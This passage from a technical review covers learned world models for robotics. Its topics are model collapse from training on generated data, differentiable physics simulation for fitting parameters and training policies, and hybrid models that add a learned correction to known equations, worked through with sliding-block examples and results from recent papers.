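Each term is the fraction of the pool that is new and real. With equal batches and a constant real share, $b_t/N_{t+1}$ falls roughly as $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so any constant share above zero is enough, but a share that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ shrinks too fast. Even with no new real data, accumulation keeps the expected squared error of the mean below twice that of the first fit. For the block, that error is at most 0.04 cm², compared with 0.64 cm² after 50 rounds of replacement.

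Convergence can still take impractically long. If less than half of each batch is generated, the fit improves as fast as it would on real data alone. Above half, the improvement slows. With nine tenths generated, the squared error of the mean falls only as $t^{-0.2}$, so cutting that error tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds. This may partly explain why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), which analyses the same question geometrically, concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

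Developers may also train on output from other people's models. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed groups of models that learn from one another. Their stability condition limits the weight on synthetic data, and the limit is lower when each model is more sensitive to changes in the others. This could matter for robotics, where many teams start from the same few video models.

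### Replacing real robot data with generated data

The robot systems described so far do not run the full loop, and most use generated data only to train the policy. One round of that is enough to test whether generated data can replace real data. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *DexTouch-WM*, using a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. Their world model predicts both video and the pressure on the hand's touch sensors. They trained it on 100 hours of people handling objects while wearing pressure-sensing gloves and five hours of robot data, then adapted it to four new tasks: placing shoes, putting a phone on a stand, stacking bowls and standing a bottle upright.

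They adapted the world model in two versions, one trained on 200 robot recordings per task and the other on 100 robot recordings and 100 human demonstrations per task. They then trained three existing robot policies on either 200 real robot recordings per task or 100 real and 100 generated ones. To generate each recording, the world model took the starting images and action sequence from a real recording it had not been trained on and predicted everything the robot would have seen and felt. The scores below are averages over the four tasks on the physical robot, where 1 is full completion.

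| Policy | 200 real | 100 real + 100 generated, model adapted on robot data | 100 real + 100 generated, model adapted on robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| X-VLA | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.400 |

All three policies did worse with data from the model adapted on both robot and human recordings than with real data. X-VLA's average includes a zero on the bottle task. But this version of the model was better for evaluating policies. When Qin and colleagues ran the same three policies inside each world model and on the robot, its scores had an average correlation of 0.844 with the real-robot scores, compared with 0.646 for the other version.

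Each correlation rests on only three policies, so the ranking of the two versions is shaky. Both also overrated the policies. On the shoe task, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 0.45 on the robot and at least 0.90 in either model. Overrating does little harm if a model is only used to pick the best policy and still orders them correctly. But an imitation policy learns from the individual images and touch readings, and here real actions were paired with partly wrong observations. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a more accurate predictor can still produce less useful training data.

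Each policy had ten attempts per task, so the small drop for FTP-1 could be chance. The experiment also included no comparison with policies trained on the 100 real recordings alone, so the generated half of the data may well have helped a little, but less than real data would have.

That reading fits the results of Xue and colleagues, who added generated attempts to the real ones instead of replacing them. They capped the generated share at 30% and allowed less while the policy was still uncertain. Without this schedule, success on an insertion task fell from 95% to 61%, about the same as the 63% from training without generated data. Dropping all of their safeguards together gave 86% but took more than three times as many training steps, so the schedule's role is not entirely clear. Their world model also depended heavily on fresh recordings of the robot's own attempts. The similarity between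 its predicted video and the real video, where 1 is identical, was 0.43 after training on human demonstrations alone and 0.91 after training on the robot's attempts.

### The argument for physical constraints

These results bear on the main argument for building physics into a world model that trains on its own output. It can be put in four steps:

1. A learned world model makes errors.
2. Its output holds no information beyond its training data and the assumptions built into it.
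3. Retraining on that output therefore compounds the errors.
4. Physical law supplies information from outside the loop, so it can stop the drift.

Shumailov and colleagues list three causes of error in learned models, and all three apply to the block. The sample is finite, as in the bell-curve example. The network may be unable to represent the truth. For example, a network whose output changes smoothly blurs the jump between a block that stops at the table's edge and one that falls off. Training may also aim at the wrong target. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that standard losses such as squared error push a model towards the average outcome. A network trained this way on the two groups of pushes that Kloss and colleagues recorded would predict a spot between them. Retraining on its output would then remove the two groups from the data.

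The claim about information holds for a closed loop. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats it as true by definition, counting any change that a model's own samples make to its predictions as a loss. A policy can still learn from generated data, much as someone who knows the rules of chess improves by playing. The loop is also often open, because anything that filters or labels the output with knowledge from elsewhere adds information. Examples include a person who discards bad clips and the separately trained reward model that Xue and colleagues use to mark generated attempts as successes or failures. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found that self-training works in areas where something can check the answers, such as code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere.

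The weakest step in the argument is that errors compound over repeated retraining. They do so when generated data replace real data, and even then not always. In the molecule experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the error jumped in the first round on generated data and then barely rose over the remaining rounds. If the original data stay in a growing training pool, the error from sampling noise is bounded, and fresh real data can remove it over time. Systematic error persists, but it is also bounded if real data remain a constant share of the training data. The direct evidence for compounding comes from text, images and simple statistical models. In robotics, one round of training on generated data has given mixed results, and compounding over many rounds is mostly a prediction.

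Physical law adds information that the training set lacks. For the sliding block, it fixes the stopping distance at $v^2/(2\mu g)$, so the distance grows with the square of the release speed after any number of retraining rounds, even if no one recorded a fast slide. But the law does not specify $\mu$. If each round refits $\mu$ to 50 generated slides, the estimate wanders just as the mean of the bell curve did. Physics therefore limits the drift to quantities that the equations leave open.

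A wrong law causes a different problem. Suppose the equation assumes constant friction and the real table has a worn patch. The first fit misses the patch, and every slide the model then generates has constant friction, so the mismatch does not grow. But if the generated slides replace the real ones, the only evidence of the patch is lost after one round.

A self-training model therefore needs outside information, and physical law is one candidate. A simulator that corrects generated motions before each retraining is another way to bring in that law. New measurements are a third option, and the simplest for many tasks. Ten pushes on the real table would give the average stopping distance to within about 0.3 cm, compared with the 0.8 cm error left after 50 rounds of refitting. They would also determine $\mu$, which the equation could then use to predict stopping distances at speeds that nobody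 has recorded.

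## Differentiable dynamics and fitting physical parameters

Rearranging the stopping-distance formula $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$ gives a sliding block's friction coefficient from one measured slide. When a robot pushes a T-shaped block at one corner, the motion has no such formula and has to be simulated. Engineers guess the parameters, simulate the push, compare the result with a recording and use derivatives to improve the guess, a process called system identification. They can also use the same derivatives to train a policy, which is where most of the problems with them arise.

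### Friction from one slide

Suppose a block leaves the finger at 1 m/s and stops after 0.204 m. The true $\mu$ is 0.25, but the engineer starts with a guess of 0.30. For that guess the formula predicts 0.170 m, which is 0.034 m short. The derivative of the distance with respect to $\mu$ is

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{v^2}{2\mu^2 g} = -\frac{d}{\mu}$$

or $-0.566$ m per unit of $\mu$ at the guess. To lengthen the slide by 0.034 m, $\mu$ has to fall by $0.034/0.566 = 0.060$, to 0.240. This is one step of Newton's method, which treats the curve as a straight line and moves to where the line meets the measurement. The real curve bends, so the step goes slightly too far. At 0.240 the prediction is 0.212 m and the derivative is $-0.885$, and a second step gives 0.2496.

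For this formula, each step squares the relative error, which goes from 20% to 4% to 0.16%. This works only if the starting guess is reasonable. A guess of 0.50, twice the true value, gives zero after the first step, and any higher guess gives a negative friction coefficient. Practical fitting programs therefore limit the size of each step.

Measurement error limits the accuracy of the fitted $\mu$ more than the arithmetic does. A 1 cm error in the measured distance shifts $\mu$ by about 0.012, however many fitting steps follow. An engineer who hasn't measured the release speed also can't determine $\mu$ from the stopping distance, because a block released at 1.1 m/s on a table with $\mu = 0.3025$ stops in the same place. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, lists this identifiability problem as one of two that recur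 in system identification, the other being that the real material may behave in ways the simulator can't express. Filming the whole slide would separate friction from speed, because the rate of slowing depends on $\mu$ and not on the release speed. Filming a free slide can't reveal the block's mass, because mass cancels out of the equation of motion.

With a single unknown, the engineer could estimate the derivative by running the simulation twice, at 0.300 and 0.301, and dividing the difference in the results by 0.001. PhysAvatar, a system that fits the density and two stiffnesses of a garment to video, uses this method because its cloth simulator doesn't compute derivatives. But each further unknown requires another simulation, so a policy network with tens of thousands of weights would require tens of thousands of simulations for each gradient.

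### One time step, forwards and backwards

At each time step, a simulator computes the forces, solves for the acceleration, and integrates to get the new velocity and position. For the block, the friction force is $-\mu m g$ and the acceleration is $-\mu g$. For a robot arm, finding the accelerations requires solving a set of linear equations, because a torque at one joint also accelerates the others.

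Differentiating the step means working out how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. While the block is sliding freely, the update rule from the first section gives

$$\frac{\partial v_{t+1}}{\partial v_t} = 1, \quad \frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial v_t} = \Delta t, \quad \frac{\partial v_{t+1}}{\partial \mu} = -g\,\Delta t, \quad \frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial \mu} = -\tfrac{1}{2}g\,\Delta t^2$$

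In the step where the block stops, the new velocity is zero whatever the old one was. The first derivative becomes 0, the second becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t$, and the two with respect to $\mu$ are also 0.

The chain rule combines these along the rollout. The backward sweep starts at the final position and works towards the first step, carrying the sensitivity of that final position to the block's speed. With $\mu = 0.30$ and steps of a tenth of a second, the block stops during the fourth step:

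| Step | Speed at its start (m/s) | Sensitivity of final position to that speed (s) | Contribution to $\partial x/\partial\mu$ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.411 | 0.15 | −0.098 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.25 | −0.196 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.35 | −0.294 |

Early steps contribute more because friction that slows the block early reduces the distance covered in every later step. The contributions add up to $-0.589$ m per unit of $\mu$, compared with $-0.566$ from the formula. The coarse time step causes this difference and also lengthens the predicted slide from 0.170 to 0.173 m. A finer step would reduce both errors.

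One backward sweep gives the derivative with respect to every parameter, and the computation it takes doesn't grow with the number of parameters, whereas a forward sweep's grows in proportion to it. The backward sweep needs more memory because it uses the states in reverse order, so the program has to store or recompute them. A rollout of 1,000 steps with ten solver iterations each has 10,000 intermediate results to store. Checkpointing, a common remedy, stores a few of the states and re-simulates the steps between them.

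For a whole robot, engineers usually compute derivatives with automatic differentiation. The software has a derivative rule for each elementary operation, such as a multiplication or a sine, and applies the chain rule to the operations the program ran. The result is exact for that run except at corners, where the software follows a convention. Shu and colleagues give the example of $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$ and so has a slope of 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation under the usual convention returns 0 at $x = 0$.

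### Differentiating a contact solver

Contact makes the step harder to differentiate, because an engine cannot simply write down the contact forces. Two rigid bodies are either apart, with no force between them, or touching, with a force that pushes them apart. In the usual notation,

$$0 \le \phi \;\perp\; \lambda \ge 0$$

where $\phi$ is the gap, $\lambda$ is the push over the time step, and the symbol between them means that at least one of the two is zero. The engine searches for pushes that satisfy this at every contact at once, along with the friction limits, and it usually does so by repeated correction.

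Automatic differentiation can record all of those corrections and go back through them. Implicit differentiation skips them. It uses only the fact that the solver's answer $s$ satisfies some equation $g(s, \theta) = 0$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. If $\theta$ changes a little, $s$ has to change so that $g$ stays at zero, which gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial s}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}$$

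A half-kilogram block resting on a slightly springy table with a stiffness $k$ of 4,905 N/m sinks until the spring carries its weight, so $g = k\delta - mg = 0$ and the depth $\delta$ is 1 mm. The formula gives $\partial\delta/\partial k = -\delta/k$, which is correct, since making the table 1% stiffer reduces the depth by about 1%.

The two methods can disagree if the solver stops early, as real-time engines do after a few corrections. Suppose the solver starts at $\delta = 0$, moves the block down in proportion to the unbalanced force, and stops after that one correction at 0.5 mm. The unbalanced force at the start is the block's weight, which doesn't depend on $k$, so differentiating through the solver's steps gives zero. The implicit formula, evaluated at 0.5 mm, gives half the correct derivative.

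Shu and colleagues compared the derivative of the solver's actual corrections with the gradient from the implicit formula, using a simulated chain of masses joined by springs. For the stiffest springs and ten or fewer solver sweeps, the two gradients were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 (1 means the same direction). They then fitted the spring stiffnesses on 40 random problems with each gradient. When the same truncated solver had produced the target motion, the two did about equally well from two sweeps upwards. When the target came from a fully converged simulation, the derivative of the actual corrections did better on all 40 problems at up to four sweeps. At four sweeps, it left 0.23% of the initial loss, against 46% for the implicit formula. The difference disappeared by about sixteen sweeps.

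Recordings of real objects are closer to the second case, since no truncated solver produced them. Anyone fitting parameters to real data should therefore either differentiate the corrections the solver ran or run it for longer.

### PIN-WM: parameters from video

*PIN-WM* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) applies the same idea to a three-dimensional object that a robot pushes, using images instead of tape-measure readings. The unknowns are the object's mass, inertia, friction and restitution (how much it bounces). Both of the paper's tasks depend heavily on these properties. In one, a robot pushes a flat object to a marked pose, and in the other it pokes an object that is lying down until it stands upside down.

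The method starts with the object's shape, the movements of the robot's fingertip and ordinary colour images. First, the robot moves a camera around the stationary object, and software fits a cloud of small coloured discs so that their rendered images match the photographs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. The loss is mainly the squared difference between rendered and real pixels, with extra terms for structural similarity and for keeping the discs on a consistent surface. The discs then stay fixed to the object, so the method can render an image of it in any simulated pose.

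Next, the robot pushes the object in a straight line while a camera films it. The simulator applies the same fingertip movements to a rigid-body model with guessed parameters $\theta$, renders each predicted frame $\hat{I}_i$ and compares it with the filmed frame $I_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \|\hat{I}_i(\theta) - I_i\|^2$$

Gradients pass from the pixels to the object's pose, back through the contact solver, and then to $\theta$. The solver models contact as hard, and implicit differentiation of its solution gives the gradient. The simulated tests use motion data from only one push.

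Because the fitted values are still somewhat wrong, the policy trains on many slightly different copies of the model. For each episode, the program draws every physical parameter, and the discs' colour and lighting, from within 10% of the fitted value. The policy takes only images as input and runs on the robot without further training.

Li and colleagues compared success rates over 100 simulated attempts and 20 real ones for each task (in %):

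| Method | Push, simulated | Flip, simulated | Push, real | Flip, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-WM | 97 | 83 | 75 | 65 |
| PIN-WM without the varied copies | 92 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| ASID (fits 3D physics without gradients) | 58 | 11 | 40 | 10 |
| 2D Physics (gradients, but flat motion only) | 55 | 8 | 35 | 5 |
| Wide random parameters, no fitting | 33 | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| RoboGSim (fits appearance only) | 19 | 21 | 30 | 15 |
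| Diffusion Policy (imitation, 100 demonstrations) | 13 | 10 | – | – |
| Dreamer V2 (data-driven model, 100 pushes) | 1 | 0 | – | – |

Dreamer V2 failed almost completely with 100 pushes, a hundred times as many as the physics-based methods had. But that is very little data for a model that learns everything from images, so the result only shows how it performs when data are scarce. The team left both data-driven methods out of the real tests because collecting enough real recordings would have cost too much.

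On the real robot, the varied copies added two successes in 20 attempts at pushing and one at flipping, which could easily be chance. PIN-WM's lead over ASID on flipping, 13 successes to 2, is unlikely to be chance. On slippery glass, where a light touch moves the object a long way, PIN-WM pushed the T-shaped block into place in 45% of attempts and ASID in 5%.

In the simulated pushing task, PIN-WM estimated a friction coefficient of 0.0305, close to the true value of 0.030, while ASID estimated 0.0445. PIN-WM's mass estimate was less accurate, at 0.76 kg for a 1 kg object. This was an easy version of the test, because the program fitted one parameter at a time and held the others at their true values. A push reveals little about mass because friction and inertia both increase with it. For the same reason, the mass error had little effect on pushing. Policies trained with the exact parameters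 succeeded in 98% of simulated pushes, only one percentage point more than those trained with PIN-WM.

The range can be narrow because the parameters are roughly known. A policy that has to work for every plausible friction coefficient does badly at any particular one. When the team instead drew the parameters from a wide range around the true values, pushing succeeded 33% of the time. Success rose to 56% when they halved that range and 78% when they halved it again.

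PIN-WM also needs the object's shape, which the robot does not measure by pushing. With the noisiest shapes tested, its one-step position error in flipping rose from 1.4 cm to 7.7 cm, still below ASID's 14 cm with a perfect shape. Shadows that move with the robot distort the pixel comparison, and the rigid-body equations cannot model soft objects.

### Where the gradients fail

Gradient-based fitting fails when a small change in a parameter doesn't change the prediction, which often happens with contact. Suppose a finger pushes the resting half-kilogram block with 2 N. At the true $\mu$ of 0.25, friction can resist at most 1.23 N, so the block moves. If the engineer's guess is 0.50, friction in the model can resist up to 2.45 N, so the simulated block doesn't move, and it still wouldn't at 0.49. The derivative is therefore zero, and the fit stays at 0.50 even though the prediction is wrong.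 The same problem arises with a policy that hasn't yet touched an object, because small changes in the finger's path don't move the object. A more precise derivative would not help, since the true derivative is zero.

Jumps cause a less visible error. For example, a policy might slide the block toward a table edge 30 cm from the release point and get a reward of 1 if the block stays on and 0 if it falls off. For almost any single slide, a tiny change in speed leaves the reward unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Release speeds vary between attempts, and pushing harder raises the chance of a fall, so the average reward does depend on the push. But averaging the derivatives over a million slides still gives zero. A cruder method, called a zeroth-order gradient, finds the right slope by varying the speed at random and checking which attempts scored better, without differentiating the simulator.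 A gradient that uses the simulator's derivatives is called first-order. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used in robotics, is zeroth-order.

In 2022, Suh and colleagues examined when first-order gradients have an advantage. According to Shu and colleagues' summary, this depends on how smooth the problem is, and the advantage can reverse when contact is abrupt or stiff.

Many engines replace abrupt contact with a stiff spring. With a spring of 100,000 N/m and steps of a millisecond, a 1 mm difference in the block's position during contact with a wall changes its speed by 0.2 m/s in a single step. The derivative exists, but it is very large and applies only during the few milliseconds of contact. A softer spring reduces the derivative but makes the physics less accurate. At 4,905 N/m, a block that hits the wall at 1 m/s pushes it in by a centimetre.

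Long rollouts can make gradients unreliable even without contact. The backward sweep multiplies together the derivatives of successive steps, so the factor $L$ that governs error growth in a rollout also governs gradient growth. For the toppling stick, $L$ is about 1.1 per 20 milliseconds, and the gradient can grow by a factor of 6.7 over 20 steps and 13,800 over 100. Tiny differences in the starting tilt then produce very different gradients, and their average is mostly noise. Metz and colleagues documented this in several kinds of chaotic system in 2021. Each gradient is correct, but the variance between them can grow exponentially with rollout length.

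Shu and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they bounced their chain of masses between two walls. Across launches that differed by about one part in a million, the spread of the gradients grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps. With only one wall, the chain bounced once and left, and the spread stayed flat. They don't claim that the chain is chaotic.

They also found a more practical limit when they ran the same simulation in single precision (about seven significant digits), as is common on graphics processors, and in double precision. The losses differed by at most about two parts in ten thousand, but the cosine between the two gradients fell to 0.79 after 80 steps and 0.48 after 320. A run on other hardware gave 0.25 at 320 steps. An engineer who monitored only the loss or the size of the gradient would not have noticed the problem.

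Researchers have not yet settled which failure matters most in practice. Onoda and colleagues (2026) found that on standard robot benchmarks, keeping variance low mattered more than detecting the bias that jumps cause.

### Smoothing, short windows and a second model

One fix is to average over random variations, which smooths out the kinks. If the finger presses with 1 N, which is too little to move the block, the derivative of the block's speed with respect to the force is zero. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 N to the force and average the block's speed after a tenth of a second over many draws. The force exceeds the friction limit in about 23% of the draws, so the average speed rises with the force by about 0.045 m/s per newton, which gives the optimiser a nonzero gradient to follow. The drawback is that the averaged model predicts a speed of 0.8 cm/s for a block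 that is standing still.

The same idea also applies to collision checks. In *Dream to Drive*, Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies through Waymax, a simulator with known vehicle dynamics. Its yes-or-no collision check has no useful derivative, so they replaced it with the overlap of two smooth Gaussian shapes, one for each car. They admit that the resulting signal is sparse.

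For long rollouts, the standard remedy is to cut them short. SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic, from 2021) differentiates through only $H$ steps and leaves the rest of the task to a critic, a second network that estimates future reward from the current state:

$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r_h + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

Here $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$, $\gamma$ is the discount and $V$ is the critic. With $H = 16$, the toppling stick's gradient can grow by a factor of at most about 4.6. The critic also smooths the problem because it is a network, but its estimates are biased while it is still learning. A later variant, AHAC, adapts the window to avoid the stiffest contacts. Shu and colleagues report that in 2025 Schwarke and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to walk using short windows and a critic in a smoothed simulator, and that the policy worked on the real robot without further training.

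The third fix avoids differentiating the simulator. In *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025) run an ordinary simulator forwards and train a small network alongside it to predict the next state. To update the policy, their method, DMO, takes derivatives from the network but evaluates them at the states the simulator produced. The network's errors do not accumulate along the rollout because every step starts from a simulated state.

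On six simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a robot hand, DMO reached its final performance in under four million samples, less than a tenth of what PPO needed. It scored higher than PPO did after 160 million samples and cut training time by up to 20%. It performed about as well as SHAC, which used the simulator's true derivatives. This suggests that exact derivatives added little on these tasks.

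In the most informative test, an ablation, Amigo and colleagues kept the algorithm and the learned network the same but let the network generate the trajectories as well. Average final performance fell to little more than half. They also compared the gradients with those of a differentiable simulator, and the decoupled version's were closer in direction. A policy trained with the decoupled version walked on a real four-legged Unitree Go2, and another balanced the same robot on its front legs.

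This limits model exploitation because, if the trajectories and rewards come from a trustworthy simulator, an error in the learned network can point the policy in a poor direction but can't create a false reward. The policy can still exploit errors in the simulator. DMO also needs a reward with useful derivatives, which many tasks lack. A fixed bonus for staying upright, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the critic has to supply the gradient.

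In a follow-up, the same group replaced the simulator with a learned model. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) uses a large video model, trained on recordings of real robots, to generate the trajectories and a much smaller network to supply the gradients. The small network works on a compressed version of each generated image and only has to be accurate over one step. The largest task, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid grasps a box by its handle and lifts it, used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 20.9 hours of data.

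Inside the video models, the policies earned higher rewards than PPO and two other reinforcement-learning methods. Those rewards come from the learned model, so they are weaker evidence than real attempts would be, but the policies also ran on the physical robots without further training. With a learned forward model, policies again exploited the model's errors. The team looked for policies that earned falsely high rewards, ran them on the real robot to collect data where the model was wrong, and retrained the model. On the humanoid task, seven rounds of this took 4.4 of the 20.9 hours. A physics engine would have made some of those rounds unnecessary, but the paper points out that engines struggle with things like a folding T-shirt.

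Other methods instead take the gradient from known physics. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) simulates a quadrotor as a point mass plus a learned correction to its acceleration, but passes the gradient through the point-mass equations alone. The correction makes the prediction accurate, and the gradient takes little compute because the equations are simple. *DiffContact* (2026) runs the forward simulation in RaiSim, an engine for legged robots, and uses a separate calculation to get the contact derivatives from the simulated forces over half-second windows.

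### Which engines offer gradients

In their November 2026 survey, Shu and colleagues compared the software that engineers can use today. Many engines have derivatives for only some of their physics, and the handling of contact differs a good deal:

| Engine | Where it provides gradients | How it treats contact |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | Some of its solvers; none through MuJoCo Warp | Depends on the solver |
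| Genesis | Its particle-and-grid solver for soft materials | Depends on the solver |
| Brax (original version) | Rigid bodies | Impulses, with a correction for overlap |
| DiffMJX | Rigid bodies, with adaptive time steps for accuracy | Softened; can substitute other contact derivatives |
| Dojo | Rigid bodies | Nearly hard when simulating, softer for derivatives |
| Nimble | Rigid bodies | Hard; can substitute a direction where the gradient is zero |
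| DiffIPC | Soft solids | A barrier force that keeps surfaces apart |

In Newton, MuJoCo Warp, the version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors, does not provide gradients. This matters for robotics because a team that wants its contact model must get gradients elsewhere. Isaac Gym, which Amigo and colleagues used to train the Go2 robot, has no gradients either. A team with an established simulator will therefore often find it easier to add a second model for the backward pass than to switch to a new engine.

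The choice of engine matters less when fitting only a few parameters. A recording of one push is short, so the gradient has little time to blow up, and the object is in contact for most of the recording. An engineer can also try several starting values, which would have fixed the case where the guessed friction was too high for the block to move.

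## Known equations with a learned correction

Better parameters help only if some setting of them reproduces the real motion, and often none does. In a hybrid model, a network then learns the residual, the part of the motion that the equations miss. One step of such a model is

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, r_t;\, \theta), \qquad r_t = N_\phi(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $F$ the known equations with parameters $\theta$, and $N_\phi$ a network with weights $\phi$. The designer has to choose where the correction $r$ enters $F$, and this choice determines which laws still hold when the network is wrong.

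### Where the network can act

Suppose a film of oil on the table adds a drag that grows with speed, so that the sliding block slows at $2.45 + 0.5v$ m/s². The 2.45 is ordinary friction with $\mu = 0.25$. The engine includes friction but not the oil, so the network has to supply the $0.5v$. It could do so in several places:

| Where the correction enters | Correction that reproduces the drag | What holds whatever the network outputs |
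|---|---|---|
| A parameter | Raise $\mu$ by $0.051v$ | Friction grows with the load, and opposes the motion as long as $\mu$ stays positive |
| A force | $-0.25v$ N | Newton's second law, so a heavier block responds less |
| An acceleration | $-0.5v$ m/s² | Position and velocity stay consistent |
| The action | None, once the finger has let go | Every equation, including those for contact |
| The predicted state | About $-0.05v$ m/s on the speed per tenth of a second, plus a small shift in position | Nothing |

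Corrections that give the same predictions for every recorded slide can give different ones when the block's mass changes. Suppose a half-kilogram weight is added to the block, doubling its mass, and the drag force from the oil stays the same. The drag then slows the block half as much. A model that learned the correction as a force gets this right because it divides that force by the new mass, and it predicts a slide of 19.1 cm from 1 m/s. A model that learned a change in $\mu$ or in the acceleration still predicts 18.0 cm, as it did without the weight.

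On a robot arm, the mass becomes a matrix:

$$M(q)\,\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q})\,\dot{q} + g(q) = \tau$$

Here $q$ holds the joint angles and $\tau$ the torques. The mass matrix $M(q)$ determines how strongly a torque at one joint accelerates that joint and all the others. The remaining terms cover gravity and the forces from the arm's rotation. If the network predicts $\tau$, even a badly wrong shoulder torque accelerates the elbow in the proportion set by the arm's inertia. A network that predicted the joint accelerations would have to learn those proportions from data.

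*NeuralActuator* (Dou, Onyemelukwe et al., 2026) learns torques for cheap robot arms this way. Friction and slack in the gears make motor current a poor guide to torque in these arms, and they have no torque sensors to provide training targets. The team therefore ran the predicted torques through a differentiable simulator and compared the resulting poses with recorded ones. Over test rollouts of about ten seconds, the average error was about 3 degrees per joint. Because the network needs the recorded motor current at every step, it can replay a motion but cannot yet predict the outcome of new commands. Training a policy in it would require a separate model of the current.

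Correcting the predicted state is the most flexible choice and also the riskiest. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physics-Guided Residual Dynamics for Deformable Object Simulation*, tried having a network shift the positions of simulated points on a soft object. The simulation occasionally blew up and stopped returning valid numbers, probably because the shifted positions no longer matched the velocities. Their final system, PGRD, corrects the velocities instead and lets the positions follow:

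$$\hat{V}_{t+1} = V^{\text{sim}}_{t+1} + \Delta V, \qquad \hat{X}_{t+1} = X^{\text{sim}}_{t+1} + \Delta V\,\Delta t$$

Position and velocity now agree. But the correction comes after the simulator has handled contact, so neither formula prevents the correction from pushing a point into the table.

### A drag that friction cannot imitate

An engineer who doesn't know about the oil might refit the friction coefficient. Released at 1 m/s, the real block stops after 0.180 m, which gives $\mu = 0.283$. The refitted model gives the correct stopping distance at that speed. At 2 m/s it predicts four times the distance, 0.720 m, but the real block stops after 0.646 m. The drag is stronger at higher speeds, so no single value of $\mu$ fits both slides.

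A network that learns the missing deceleration from slides released at 1 m/s sees only speeds between 1 and 0. Above that, its output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate:

| Model | Slide from 1 m/s | Slide from 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Real block | 18.0 cm | 64.6 cm |
| $\mu = 0.25$, no drag | 20.4 cm | 81.6 cm |
| Friction refitted at 1 m/s | 18.0 cm | 72.0 cm |
| $\mu = 0.25$ plus a residual that keeps rising above 1 m/s | 18.0 cm | 64.6 cm |
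| $\mu = 0.25$ plus a residual that levels off above 1 m/s | 18.0 cm | 68.8 cm |
| $\mu = 0.25$ plus a residual that falls to zero above 1 m/s | 18.0 cm | 79.2 cm |

All three residuals fit the training slides perfectly, but the last one does worse at 2 m/s than the refitted friction. The equations limit the error, since every version still predicts that the block slows down and stops. Predicting the distance correctly requires recordings of faster slides.

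Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning*, tested a learned correction on a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Their network takes the drone's velocity and orientation and predicts the acceleration that the standard equations miss, much of which comes from air drag. They trained it on flights that averaged 1.6 m/s. On test flights of the same kind, adding the network to the equations reduced position error by 31%, from 9.7 cm to 6.7 cm. On more aggressive flights outside the training range, averaging 2.7 m/s, it reduced the error by only 18%, from 11.4 cm to 9.3 cm.

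The team also used the residual to plan flights. An optimiser looked for a path through the required waypoints that kept the predicted residual small, so that the standard equations would be nearly right throughout. An ordinary controller followed this path with an average error of 9.8 cm, compared with 11.3 cm on a conventional smooth path. The improvement is modest, and peak jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, doubled.

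### One step at a time or a whole rollout

The simplest training target for the correction is the equations' error in one step, for example the recorded acceleration minus the predicted one. Most recordings contain positions, though, and computing accelerations from them amplifies the noise. If a camera locates the block to within 1 mm every 20 milliseconds, an acceleration computed from three successive frames is typically off by about 6 m/s², while the drag on a block released at 1 m/s never exceeds 0.5 m/s². Recovering the drag by averaging would take a great many slides.

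Training on a rollout avoids this by comparing predicted positions with recorded ones. An error of 0.1 m/s² in the deceleration moves the block's stopping point by about 7 mm, which the same camera can easily detect. However, the optimiser has to assign the final error to the right steps. It usually does this with derivatives through the simulator, which have the problems with contact and long rollouts described earlier.

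Guo and colleagues trained their network on half-second rollouts with the drone's flight controller inside the simulated loop. The flight controller steers the simulated drone back towards its path, so errors accumulate more slowly. In simulation, a controller that planned with this model followed every test path more accurately than a controller whose network had learned from exact single-step drag values. The single-step network also took the motor commands as input, so the training method was not the only difference.

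*A robust and stable hybrid neural network/finite element method for 2D flows* (Jendersie, Margenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that accurate single steps are not enough for reliable long simulations. The method solves the equations of fluid flow on a coarse grid, which takes little compute, and uses a network to fill in the finer detail. The corrected flow then feeds into the next coarse step. After single-step training, long runs of flow around an obstacle developed spurious ripples, and by some measures the result was worse than the coarse solver without a network. Earlier versions of the method had not needed any special treatment, but the problem appeared after the team tuned the network further to be more accurate on its training task.

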